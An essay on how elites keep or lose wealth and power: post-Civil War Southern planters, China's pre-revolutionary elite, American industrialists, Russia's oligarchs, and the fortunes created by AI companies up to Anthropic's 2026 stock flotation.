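Rich Southerners fell far behind rich Northerners during the 1860s. Among households in the richest 5 per cent nationally in 1860, those in the South that probably owned slaves had about 73 per cent less wealth in 1870 than those in the North. Southern households that probably owned no slaves had about 61 per cent less.

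### Sons and grandsons

If wealth passed down only through gifts and inheritance, Ager and colleagues would have expected slaveholders' sons to be 5 to 8 per cent poorer in 1900 than the sons of comparable families. They found no such gap, and sons from the richest slaveholding families were 5 to 15 per cent ahead. In the published version, they are a little more cautious, concluding that the sons "almost entirely recovered" by 1900 and that the grandsons had "completely converged" by 1940.

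In the working paper, the grandsons of rich slaveholders were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than their counterparts to have attended high school, and 2 to 5 points more likely to have a white-collar job. Most did not have higher incomes.

The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the study estimates the sons' wealth from their occupations and where they lived. It assigns each farmer the typical wealth of farmers in his county, whether he owned 50 acres or 5,000. The same method estimates the fathers' losses in 1870, when actual wealth is known, reasonably well. Even so, the study is better evidence that planters' sons returned to good occupations than that they rebuilt great estates.

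They also recovered only relative to other Southerners. In 1900, Southern sons were still about 12 to 26 per cent behind the sons of Northerners who had been equally rich before the war, and in 1940 Southern grandsons earned 6 to 10 per cent less than their Northern counterparts. Ager and colleagues attribute this mainly to the South's weak agriculture and late industrialization, which held back rich families whether or not they had owned slaves.

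### Connections, marriage and skills

Inherited talent, business skill and experience of managing plantation labour don't explain the recovery well. The results hold among families with the same surname, which counts against inherited talent. Slaveholders' sons also caught up in towns, where the comparison families were often merchants or manufacturers who presumably had at least as much business skill. Plantation experience fits poorly because the sons of small slaveholders recovered, as did sons in counties that grew little cotton.

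Ager and colleagues think connections are the most likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, especially of those who had lost less. A father-in-law with some money left could lend it when banks would not. One study of North Carolina found that more than 60 per cent of new textile mill owners there came from prominent planter or farming families. In Georgia, Edward Copelan, whose family had lost its slaves and much of its wealth, left farming, became a clerk and then did very well as a merchant.

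The marriage evidence is indirect. The 1900 census does not name a wife's father, so the study infers his wealth from her first name, her state and the years around her birth. An older view is that the planters never recovered. The historian C. Vann Woodward cited a study of 254 Southern industrialists, about 80 per cent of whom came from families without slaves. But a similar share of all white households, 79 per cent, owned no slaves, so the study does not show that slaveholders' sons were shut out of industry.

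In 1832 Georgia gave away land by lottery, and researchers who followed the winners found that their descendants were no richer than the losers' descendants. The windfalls faded within families, much as the losses of 1865 did, which supports the idea that money alone matters less than it seems.

### The planters' return to power

Most planters kept their land. Congress discussed dividing up the estates of former rebels, but by 1866 the chance to do so had passed. The land was worth 60 per cent less in the main cotton states, but it was still an important asset because people who had been enslaved needed somewhere to farm and few could afford to buy.

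Former slaveholders continued to hold many seats in Southern legislatures after the Civil War. ProMarket's *American Slaveholders Lost Their Wealth but Kept Their Political Power* (2026) reports that their share of Southern legislators rose in 1866, fell briefly in the late 1860s and recovered in the early 1870s. It fell while Congress controlled Reconstruction, the rebuilding of the Southern states, and required those states to let Black men vote. In Texas, former slave owners made up more than half of state legislators until the late 1890s, Bellani, Hager and Maurer found in *The Long Shadow of Slavery*. Counties that grew more cotton were more likely to elect them.

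The planters and their allies won back control partly through terror. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups attacked Black voters and workers, and by 1877 the Democrats, then the party of white supremacy, governed every Southern state. Legislatures passed vagrancy laws that made it harder for Black workers to leave, and crop-lien laws that gave landowners first claim on their tenants' harvests. From 1890 they added poll taxes and literacy tests for voters. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

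So the old elite needed roughly a decade to regain control of the state governments and another 15 to 30 years to shut most Black citizens out of politics by law. These laws removed the voters with the strongest reasons to break up the planters' power, and the exclusion lasted until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Unlike the closing of Venice's Great Council, the laws did not reserve office for particular families. A poor white man could still rise, though poll taxes kept many poor white men from voting.

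### China's old elite after two revolutions

China went much further than the United States in acting against its old elite. After 1949 the Communist government took land from landlords and rich peasants, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 it disrupted schooling and penalized people from the wrong class background. The economist Alberto Alesina and four co-authors used archives, census data and household surveys to follow these families over three generations. They found that the revolutions made people more equal at first, but that several decades later the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earned 16 per cent more than people from other families. The grandchildren had also spent more than 11 per cent longer in education, or about one extra year if the others had nine.

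Alesina and his co-authors attribute the recovery to knowledge, skills and values passed on within families, and to kinship networks that survived both revolutions. They give skills more weight than the American study does. The grandchildren of China's landlords had above-average incomes, but the Communist Party continued to govern. The Southern planters, by contrast, regained their political position within about ten years because the federal government stopped enforcing the new order.

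In both countries, expropriation took an elite's property but left its members with ways to earn a living. Full automation would remove most of those ways. If machines did all the clerical work, a cousin could not find a ruined heir a job as a clerk, and an education would not raise the heir's income. A family that lost its capital might then stay poor for good, as Trammell and Patel expect of heirs who squander a fortune. Taxing or confiscating wealth would therefore change who was rich more permanently than emancipation did, and owners would have more reason to resist it.

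Connections might keep some of their value, since a friend could still offer a gift, a loan or a political appointment. In the American Economic Association interview, Boustan says that if some event destroyed half the wealth made in Silicon Valley, she would expect marriages, universities and friendships to help many of the families recover. This is plausible as long as their friends have jobs to offer.

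### The new industrial fortunes

In 1859 Edwin Drake drilled the first commercially successful American oil well, in Pennsylvania. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and about ten years later it controlled some 90 per cent of the country's oil refining. Cornelius Vanderbilt left about $100 million from shipping and railways when he died in 1877. In 1901 Andrew Carnegie sold his steel company for $480 million to the banker J. P. Morgan, who merged it with its rivals to form US Steel.

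*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) puts Rockefeller's wealth in 1918 at about $1.35 billion, which was about 2 per cent of US annual output and 1.8 million times US output per person. The ten richest families on its list for that year had made their fortunes in oil, steel, railways, finance, meat-packing and cars, and none had made theirs from a plantation.

The new elite took about 40 years to form, counting from 1860 to the steel merger of 1901. That estimate covers only wealth, because most industrialists never held office and had to rely on officeholders to get what they wanted.

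### How money bought influence

State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so a rich man who wanted a seat had to win over only a few dozen legislators. William Clark, who owned copper mines in Montana, won a Senate seat in 1899. A Senate committee concluded that his supporters had bribed the legislature, and he resigned in 1900. A new legislature elected him again the following year, and he served a full term. Standard Oil paid Joseph Foraker tens of thousands of dollars while he was a senator for Ohio. Foraker said the payments were legal fees, but his Senate career ended soon after they became public in 1908.

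Companies also funded election campaigns. In the presidential campaign of 1896, William McKinley's managers asked banks and corporations for contributions, and Standard Oil alone gave about $250,000. McKinley's campaign raised several times as much as that of William Jennings Bryan, who ran against the power of Eastern finance and lost.

The Supreme Court helped the industrialists most in 1895. It ruled that the government could not use its new antitrust law against a company that controlled nearly all American sugar refining, because refining was manufacturing and the law covered only commerce. It also struck down a federal income tax by five votes to four, which delayed a permanent income tax by 18 years. Nobody has shown that anyone paid for these decisions. Many of the justices had been lawyers for railways or other large companies, and they may have believed that the Constitution protected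 property from the majority.

Some industrialists bought newspapers. The railway financier Jay Gould owned the *New York World* from 1879 to 1883, and the Anaconda copper company later controlled most of Montana's daily papers. Nationally, though, the press was divided. Gould sold the *World* to Joseph Pulitzer, who used it to attack monopolies, and *McClure's Magazine* published Ida Tarbell's critical history of Standard Oil from 1902 to 1904. William Randolph Hearst, the heir to a mining fortune, made the payments to Foraker public. Aron thought this kind of division gave people some protection, since one rich man had a motive to expose another.

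### The public response

Farmers and small businesses were complaining about railway rates and monopolies by the 1870s. The main federal measures came much later, and most were weak at first.

| Measure | Year | Years after Standard Oil's founding | Early weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, against monopolies | 1890 | 20 | The Supreme Court excluded manufacturing in 1895 |
| Break-up of Standard Oil | 1911 | 41 | Shareholders kept stakes in all the successor firms |
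| Income tax | 1913 | 43 | The top rate was 7 per cent |
| Direct election of senators | 1913 | 43 | Rich donors could still pay for campaigns |
| Estate tax | 1916 | 46 | The top rate was 10 per cent |
| New Deal | from 1933 | 63 | The Supreme Court struck down several early laws |

The break-up of Standard Oil ended its monopoly but did not reduce the fortune Rockefeller had made from it. He received shares in each of the 34 firms that replaced the company, and he soon became much richer as demand for petrol grew and the share prices rose.

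The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, went further. Between 1933 and 1936 Congress separated ordinary banking from investment banking, began to regulate the stock market, protected trade unions and forced the large electricity groups to simplify or break up. It also raised the top estate tax rate to 70 per cent and the top income tax rate to 79 per cent.

### Reform, depression and war

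The economists Wojciech Kopczuk and Emmanuel Saez estimate from estate tax returns that the richest 1 per cent of Americans held close to 40 per cent of the country's wealth in the early decades of the twentieth century, and between 20 and 25 per cent from the 1970s to 2000. Most of the decline took place during the Depression, the New Deal and the Second World War. Other estimates, which Fernholz and Hagler (2024) cite in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, also put the share below 25 per cent in the 1970s, but above 40 per cent by 2012. Estate tax data show a much smaller rise over the years they cover, so it is uncertain how much the share has risen since the 1970s.

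The reforms made before 1917 cannot have done much by themselves. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the richest families' wealth grew 1.9 per cent a year faster than output per person from 1918 to 1930, when the income tax, the estate tax and the break-up of Standard Oil were all in place. The wealth of the families on their 1930 list then fell by 6 per cent a year relative to output per person until 1957.

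The early estate tax was also too low to matter. If a family pays a tax at rate t once every 30 years, the cost is equivalent to a yearly loss of about

−ln(1 − t) / 30

Spread over a generation, the 10 per cent estate tax rate of 1916 comes to 0.35 per cent a year, which a family could easily make up from its investments. A 70 per cent rate comes to 4 per cent a year, or most of an ordinary return. Few families paid that much. Rockefeller gave most of his fortune to his son and to charity during his lifetime, and a permanent tax on large gifts began only in 1932.

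The Depression probably started the decline in the concentration of wealth. American share prices fell by almost 90 per cent between 1929 and 1932, and the rich owned most of the shares. Prices eventually recovered, but the concentration of wealth did not return to its old level for at least half a century. High taxes, stronger unions and regulated finance best explain the delay. The effects of reform, depression and war are hard to separate because each crisis made higher taxes easier to pass. The top income tax rate rose to 77 per cent in the First World War, fell to 25 per cent in the 1920s and reached 94 per cent in the Second World War.

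This fits the argument of *The Great Leveler* that large reductions in inequality have required catastrophes, but the earlier reforms still mattered. Without the 1913 income tax amendment, Roosevelt's Congress might first have had to fight the Supreme Court over whether it could tax income from capital.

### Whether dynastic fortunes dissipate

Arnott and colleagues, two of whom are money managers, argue that great fortunes mostly disappear without help from policy. Heirs spend, give money away, invest badly, pay advisers and taxes, and divide the rest among their children. Of 76 families that were among the richest in the country between 1918 and 1968 or were famous for their wealth before then, only 29 had descendants on any Forbes 400 list, a yearly ranking of the richest Americans since 1982. Relative to output per person, the ten richest families of 1918 lost half their wealth about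 every 13 years, while the ten richest of 1968 lost half of theirs every 8 years.

Turnover has continued since. Only 34 people from the first Forbes list were still on the list in 2014, though they and their relatives held 39 per cent of its wealth. Zheng (2021) cites research finding that only 20 per cent of those on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list, and that about a tenth of the members drop off each year.

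However, falling off the list is a poor measure of decline. The minimum fortune needed to be on it rose 20-fold, from $75 million in 1982 to $1.52 billion in 2014. Arnott and colleagues' "most likely" estimate is that the original families' wealth grew about 6-fold in that time, while their figures imply that output per person grew 3.8-fold without adjusting for inflation. So the families on average grew richer relative to other Americans, even as most of them left the list. The estimate stops following a family once it drops off, so some may have declined later. A fortune can also drop off the list because it has been divided among heirs.

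The older fortunes declined rapidly partly because the families were chosen at their peak, when they had little room to rise. The decline also looks smaller on the logarithmic scale that surname studies use. The Rockefellers' wealth fell from 1.8 million times output per person in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014, a loss of 97 per cent. On a logarithmic scale they kept 75 per cent of their advantage, which implies a persistence of about 0.91 per generation and a half-life of some 230 years. They are the most favourable example, since no other family from the top ten of 1918 was still on the list. The 2014 figure counts only David Rockefeller, whose $3 billion kept him among the richest people in the world but would not have bought control of an industry.

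Arnott and colleagues treat charitable gifts as wealth returned to society. That is reasonable for measuring a family's own money, but a foundation can prolong its founder's influence. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose trustees the public does not elect, has funded medical research, universities and farming programmes since 1913.

Turnover also appears to have slowed. Fernholz and Hagler linked relatives on the Forbes list from 1985 to 2020 and measured how closely the ranking of the top 200 families in one year matched their ranking five years later. Their measure, which equals 1 when the order is identical, rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100, and the top 50 families' share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35 to almost 55 per cent. Part of this trend could be due to Forbes getting better at finding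 fortunes, which would have left fewer to add later.

The argument that fortunes dissipate naturally also depends on ordinary returns. Arnott and colleagues list ten ways in which rich families lose money, including taxes, fees, gifts, spending and division among heirs. If each takes 1 per cent of a fortune a year, a fortune that earns 5 per cent shrinks by 5 per cent a year and halves in 14 years. If it earned 50 per cent, the same losses would leave it growing by 40 per cent a year, faster than an economy growing at 30 per cent. But income tax would take more as the return rose, and heirs might spend more too.

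## Russia's oligarchs

America's industrialists took about 40 years to build their fortunes. Russia produced a comparable class of owners in about five years, during peacetime and while its economy was shrinking. In 1991 the state owned almost every large enterprise, and by 1997 private owners controlled most of the oil and metals industries. Russians call the richest of them oligarchs, meaning businessmen with enough money to influence national politics. They lost most of that influence within a few years, though many kept their money.

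### From cooperatives to oil companies

A 1988 Soviet law let people set up cooperatives, small private businesses that could charge their own prices, and the first commercial banks opened soon afterwards. State enterprises still sold many goods at low official prices, so anyone who could buy metal at the official price and sell it at the market price made a large profit. The younger oligarchs made their first money from such price gaps, according to *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005). When Russia freed most prices in January 1992, most of these oligarchs already owned trading companies, banks or investment funds.

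Inflation then ruined most of the people who might have bid against them. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) reports that prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996. Soviet-era savings were therefore almost worthless by the time the state sold its best companies.

Between 1992 and 1994 the government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state enterprises. Few people knew what a voucher was worth, and investors with cash bought many of them cheaply. Kakha Bendukidze, for example, collected enough to buy control of the engineering firm Uralmash for a fraction of its later price. Managers also did well, because they could influence who got the shares in their own companies. The gas monopoly Gazprom exchanged about 59 per cent of its shares for vouchers. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, values those shares at $2.5 billion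 in October 1995 and estimates that managers and workers got at least $1 billion of that.

By 1995 the government badly needed money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation that year but had raised only $36 million by September, partly because parliament had banned the sale of oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way round the ban that became known as loans-for-shares. Businessmen would lend the government money and hold shares in large state companies as security. If the government had not repaid them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

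The scheme covered 12 companies and raised about $800 million. The bidders often ran the auctions themselves, and they kept rivals out. The local airport closed on the day of the auction for Surgutneftegaz, a Siberian oil company, and the company's own pension fund won.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank got 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. The table shows 45 per cent of Yukos's stock market value at three dates.

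| Date | Market value of 45% of Yukos |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | $291 million |
| End of 1999 | $106 million |
| End of 2003 | $14.8 billion |

By 2003 the stake was worth more than 90 times what Khodorkovsky had paid, but Treisman thinks the 1995 value is the fairer comparison. On that basis the discount was 45 per cent, compared with an average of 34 per cent in a study of 630 share offerings in privatisations worldwide. Buyers also faced a serious risk that the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, would win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals. The investor George Soros reportedly advised another bidder, Boris Berezovsky, to stay out because the shares he wanted were worthless.

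However, the stock market price is a weak defence of a rigged auction. More than once, a disqualified bidder opened his envelope to show an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars above the winner's. Some of these bidders may not have had the cash, but an open sale would probably have raised more.

Treisman is more convincing about the size of the scheme. The shares made up only 8 to 10 per cent of the Russian stock market, and eight of the 87 Russians on Forbes's 2008 billionaires list had anything to do with the scheme. The biggest discounts also went to Soviet-era managers. The managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz got shares in their own companies for $542 million less than the market price, while Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin together saved $185 million.

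The lenders could take full ownership only after the election, which gave them a strong reason to keep President Boris Yeltsin in office. Leading bankers helped finance his campaign. Vladimir Gusinsky, who had won nothing in the auctions, used his television network, NTV, to support Yeltsin. Yeltsin beat Zyuganov in the second round with 54 per cent of the vote. He then made Potanin a deputy prime minister and gave Berezovsky a post on the Security Council.

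### How much the oligarchs owned

In 1996 Berezovsky claimed that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. Treisman calculates that the revenues of their main industrial companies came to about 6 per cent of GDP, and he doubts that a fuller count would exceed 15 per cent.

Better data exist for 2003, when Guriev and Rachinsky's team traced the owners of about 1,700 large firms through chains of holding companies. They found that 22 business groups controlled 39 per cent of these firms' sales and 42 per cent of their jobs. The groups' share of the whole economy was probably smaller, because the sample left out small firms and many industries. The oligarchs accounted for 72 per cent of sales in oil and 80 per cent in aluminium, but only 1 per cent in natural gas, where the state kept control of Gazprom.

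The ten largest groups owned 60 per cent of the Russian stock market by value. The ten largest families owned less than 35 per cent in every continental European country with comparable data, and less than 10 per cent in Britain and the United States.

Incomes became unequal just as quickly. The table gives each group's share of national income, as estimated by Novokmet and colleagues.

| Group | End of the Soviet period | 1996 | 2015 |
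|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | under 6% | 16% | 20–22% |
| Richest 10% | under 25% | over 45% | 45–50% |
| Poorest half | 30% | under 10% | 18% |

These estimates correct household surveys with tax data that the government has published only since 2008, so the figures for the 1990s are less certain. In Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, the richest 1 per cent received much less, about 10 to 14 per cent of income. Novokmet and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the speed of Russian privatisation. Another reason is that foreigners own many of the largest companies in the other three countries, so the profits don't count as local income.

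Much of the new wealth left Russia. From 1993 to 2015 the country's exports exceeded its imports by about 10 per cent of national income a year, which should have given it large foreign assets, but its official net foreign assets in 2015 were only 25 per cent of national income. Using gaps in the balance of payments, Novokmet and colleagues estimate that rich Russians had hidden wealth abroad worth about 85 per cent of national income, with a range of 55 to 100 per cent. That is roughly as much as all the financial assets Russian households held at home. Tax was one reason to move money abroad, and fear of the Russian state was probably another.

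### How the president subdued them

In 2000 Russia's eight largest business groups had revenues of $62 billion, 50 per cent more than the federal budget, according to The Moscow Times' *'Big Eight' Out-Earn the Government*. Yet Vladimir Putin, who became president that year, broke their political power in less than four years.

Putin first moved against the oligarchs who owned television stations. In June 2000, police arrested Gusinsky, whose network, NTV, had criticised the government. Gusinsky soon went abroad, and Gazprom took over NTV in April 2001. Berezovsky, who had helped Putin into office but then turned against him, left Russia later in 2000.

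On 28 July 2000 Putin met the leading oligarchs and offered not to reopen the privatisations if they paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. Khodorkovsky, by then the richest man in Russia, openly criticised corruption in Putin's government in 2003 and funded opposition parties. Police arrested him that October. The authorities sent his oil company, Yukos, enormous tax bills and auctioned its main oil-producing unit in December 2004. The state company Rosneft acquired the unit within days. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until 2013.

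The oligarchs had few allies. In a July 2003 poll, 88 per cent of Russians said that all large fortunes were illegally acquired, and 77 per cent wanted to revise the results of privatisation at least partly. The oligarchs had also fought one another. In 1997 Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their newspapers and television channels to attack the government after Potanin won an auction for a telephone company. Aron's theory suggests that rivalry between rich media owners might have protected the public from any one of them, but it also made it easier for Putin to deal with them one at a time.

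The oligarchs who kept their companies had to be useful to the Kremlin. In 2003 it asked several of them for $10 million each to help renovate a palace near St Petersburg. Guriev and Rachinsky report that the work cost $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million.

Ukraine also had powerful oligarchs after the Soviet collapse, but they kept much more influence than Russia's did. *Oligarchic Networks of Influence and Legislatures in Developing Democracies* mapped connections between 137 Ukrainian oligarchs and more than 800 members of parliament from 2014 to 2024, and found that members loyal to the oligarchs worked against anti-corruption reforms. So oligarchs who got rich through state favours do not always obey the state. Much depends on whether one person controls the prosecutors, the courts and parliament.

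### New owners and seizures since 2022

Some of the newer fortunes belong to men with personal ties to Putin, such as the oil trader Gennady Timchenko, who had about $23 billion in 2025. OSW's *The Kremlin's Loyal Praetorians* (2026) describes a growing number of Putin's relatives and his associates' children in important positions. It interprets this as an attempt to keep the regime, and the income from corruption, in the same families after Putin's death. If the attempt works, Russia's elite could become more like an aristocracy than the oligarchs of the 1990s were.

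The 2022 invasion of Ukraine made property in Russia less secure. Oleg Tinkov, a banker who condemned the war early and clearly, sold his bank to Potanin under pressure, according to *Russia's Oligarchs and the War on Ukraine* (Marandici, 2025). In 2025 Russian courts transferred Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports, and Yuzhuralzoloto, a large gold producer, to the state. Prosecutors had argued that Domodedovo's owners were under foreign control and that the gold company's owner had misused a regional political post.

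The war also created openings for new owners, because Western companies leaving Russia often sold their businesses at symbolic prices. Marandici suggests the Kremlin may have helped choose the buyers. Some of the 21 new Russian billionaires on the 2025 Forbes list made money by buying such businesses or taking over their customers.

Most of the very rich have so far done well under this system. The combined wealth of the 15 richest Russians fell from $271 billion in 2021 to $158 billion in 2022, but recovered to $247 billion by March 2025. Eight of the 15 were already among the leading owners on Guriev and Rachinsky's list for 2003. But looking only at the 15 richest leaves out the people who lost their fortunes. Of the seven bankers in Berezovsky's boast, four had lost their main businesses by the end of 2004, three after quarrels with Putin and one in the 1998 financial crisis.

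### Whether the elite was new

The new owners included both Soviet managers and outsiders. Vagit Alekperov was the acting Soviet oil minister before he became president of LUKoil, which he had put together from some of the country's best oilfields. The founders of the food company Wimm-Bill-Dann borrowed $50,000 in 1992 to lease a production line in a Moscow dairy. Ten years later they listed the company on the New York Stock Exchange.

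In *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, Braguinsky (2009) studied 296 leading business figures of the late 1990s and found that 43 per cent came from the nomenklatura, the officials and managers who held the important posts in the Soviet system. The outsiders were younger and better educated, and a disproportionate number were Jewish, a group that had faced discrimination under the Soviet system. Most outsiders later developed their own special relationship with the government, because property was not safe without one.

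People with nomenklatura origins made up only 1 to 3 per cent of the Soviet population, according to *Long Soviet shadows* (2022), so they were between 14 and 43 times as common among the tycoons Braguinsky studied as in the population. But more than half of the tycoons were outsiders, which doesn't fit well with the view that the old elite simply took the best assets for itself. *Oligarchs, Political Ties and Nomenklatura Capitalism* (Marandici, 2024) also found only partial support for that view across the former Soviet republics.

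Continuity was greater in politics. *Long Soviet shadows* finds that about 60 per cent of the Putin-era elite had nomenklatura origins, mostly in its middle and lower ranks. The study covered the top 100 people and counted anyone who had been rising through the nomenklatura when the Soviet Union collapsed or whose parents had belonged to it, according to The Insider's *They are from the Soviet Union*. Security and military officials made up 30 to 37 per cent of the elite and overlapped only partly with the group with nomenklatura origins.

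The Moscow Times' *The Truth About Russian Elite Nepotism Isn't So Simple* (2026) argues against calling this a hereditary aristocracy, because most of the officials with nomenklatura families are the children of minor officials such as factory directors. Age also explains part of the 60 per cent, since most of these people were born in the 1950s and 1960s, and ambitious people of that generation had few ways to rise except through Soviet institutions. There is good evidence that a broad class of Soviet officials survived the collapse, but much weaker evidence that the families at the very top did.

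Soviet managers recovered more easily than the descendants of China's landlords because they were already running the factories and oilfields when the state began giving those assets away.

### How far this applies where courts are independent

Russia's oligarchs rose quickly because the state owned nearly everything and could choose who received it. The business elite formed in about five years, from the start of voucher privatisation in 1992 to the last loans-for-shares sales in 1997. No law barred newcomers afterwards, but entry at the top came to depend heavily on the Kremlin. A democracy with a mostly private economy has far less to give away. It could create owners about as quickly only if it nationalised AI companies and resold them, or handed out something new and valuable, such as claims to resources in space.

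Seizure would also be harder under independent courts. If a ruler takes a fraction p of large fortunes each year, the chance that a given fortune survives for 30 years is (1 − p)³⁰. At 5 per cent a year that chance is 21 per cent, so few families would pass a fortune on intact. At 0.1 per cent, which is closer to what an owner might expect under independent courts, it is 97 per cent. Both rates are illustrative, but they suggest how much an elite's survival could depend on the courts.

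Even unpopular foreigners can benefit from such courts. After the invasion of Ukraine, the European Union froze about €21 billion of oligarchs' assets. Most legal challenges to Western sanctions failed, but the EU's top court removed some people from the list because the evidence against them consisted of things like Google searches and machine-translated articles, Marandici reports. A court can do much less against a government that ignores it. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, but Russia refused.

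Independent courts would make an AI elite's wealth safer than the oligarchs' was, unless AI undermined property rights altogether. The courts would also protect an owner who used that wealth against an elected government, as American courts protected the industrialists in 1895. Putin's success against the oligarchs is poor evidence that a democracy could control its billionaires, because he relied on powers that a democracy is supposed to deny its leaders.

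A government that obeys its courts still has some of the same leverage. It can cancel a defence contract, refuse an export licence or delay a permit for a power station, and judges usually give officials more freedom over these decisions than over confiscation. An AI company that needed all three might be careful about whom it criticised, even if nobody could legally take its shares.

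## The fortunes made from AI, 2022 to 2026

Most of the people who have become rich from AI founded, worked for or invested in new private companies, whereas Russia's oligarchs took over existing state ones. OpenAI started the boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later its rival Anthropic, founded by seven people in 2021, went public, and hundreds of its employees became worth at least $100 million each. These fortunes appeared about as quickly as the oligarchs' did. Whether their owners form an elite depends on how their wealth compares with that of other rich people and on what it can buy.

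### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record that Elon Musk's SpaceX had set in June, as Cameron reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. At the closing price, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Cameron gives only $1.27 trillion, but also reports that the value briefly passed $2 trillion that day, which fits the Associated Press figure better.

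Founders and employees together held a quarter of the company, worth about $433 billion at the first day's close. The table shows estimates of what that stake was worth at other prices, assuming that nobody sold.

| Date | Share price | Value of founders' and employees' holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | about $370 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $433 billion |
| 20 November, close | about $89 | about $395 billion |
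| 4 December | about $120 | about $540 billion |

Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) gives the last price, about 45 per cent above the offer price. The shares had fallen below $83 in between, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). The holdings therefore gained at least $170 billion in less than two weeks.

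Employees received most of their wealth as pay. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator lists about 1.8 billion options for employees to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other shares or rights to shares. At the offer price, each option was worth about $80. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) puts the average for employees other than the founders at more than $44 million.

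Employees' wealth varied widely around that average. The investment firm Hill estimated that 598 employees had at least $100 million, and that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. That would leave at least 2,500 of the roughly 5,300 employees with $10 million or less. The number with at least $100 million is uncertain, since Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026) counted at least 400 early employees at that level.

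Anthropic's seven founders were worth about $20 billion each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). They had turned very little of this into cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that together they received nearly $2 billion from the flotation, about 1.4 per cent of what their shares were worth at the offer price.

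### The comparison with the poorest third

On the first day of trading, the financier Steven Rattner posted a chart comparing the $433 billion held by Anthropic's founders and employees with the $432 billion combined wealth of the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families. Herbst points out in *Fourteen to One* (2026) that the first figure fell below the second the next day, when the shares fell 8.5 per cent. At the price of 4 December, it was higher again by about $100 billion.

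Rattner's chart attributed $163 billion of Anthropic wealth to the founders, which leaves $270 billion for the employees. That is close to the value of the options and shares in the company's filing at $97.17 a share. Some of those awards may belong to former employees, or to people who must stay longer to own them fully, so the wealth and the headcount may not match exactly.

The other bar is harder to check because the Federal Reserve's quarterly wealth accounts have no separate figure for the poorest third. The $432 billion must come from another breakdown, probably survey data. It is also a total after debts, so one household's student loans or credit card balances cancel out another's savings. A quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so a person with one dollar and no debts has more wealth than all of them combined.

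The result also depends heavily on how many households are counted as the poorest. The poorest half own $4.3 trillion, ten times as much as the poorest third. Rattner's chart is therefore better evidence of how little the poorest Americans own than of how large a share of the country's wealth Anthropic's staff hold. The staff's $433 billion was about 0.23 per cent of all US household wealth. That is still an extraordinary amount for 5,300 people, an average of about $82 million each, including the founders.

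### How much of the country's wealth is new

According to the Federal Reserve figures that Herbst cites, wealth was already becoming more concentrated before the flotation.

| Share of US household wealth | 1989 | End of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 22.8% | 30.9% | 32.5% |
| Poorest half | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The latest share for the richest 1 per cent is the highest since the series began in 1989. Their wealth rose from $49.3 trillion to $60.3 trillion in the last 18 months of the period. Even if all the Anthropic holdings had been new in those months, they would have been only 4 per cent of the increase. Other AI companies and older technology firms probably contributed much more, but these totals don't show how much.

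OpenAI was worth $730 billion at its last valuation before June 2026 (The Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's outside shareholders include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and venture capital firms such as Sequoia (Fortune, 2026). They also include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, so some of the profits from AI will go to governments, two of which first grew rich from oil.

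Elon Musk, the richest person, was already rich when the boom began. He owns an AI company, but he first became one of the world's richest people through electric cars and rockets. He became the first person worth $1 trillion when SpaceX floated in June. That is about 3 per cent of US annual output, compared with 2 per cent for Rockefeller's fortune in 1918.

A new group of very rich people has clearly formed since 2022, but it has not replaced the old one. At the close of the first day's trading, everything Anthropic's founders and employees held came to 0.7 per cent of what the richest 1 per cent owned. America's industrialists needed about 40 years to replace the holders of earlier fortunes at the top. The AI fortunes would have to grow many times over, or spread to many more companies, before their owners held most of the top places.

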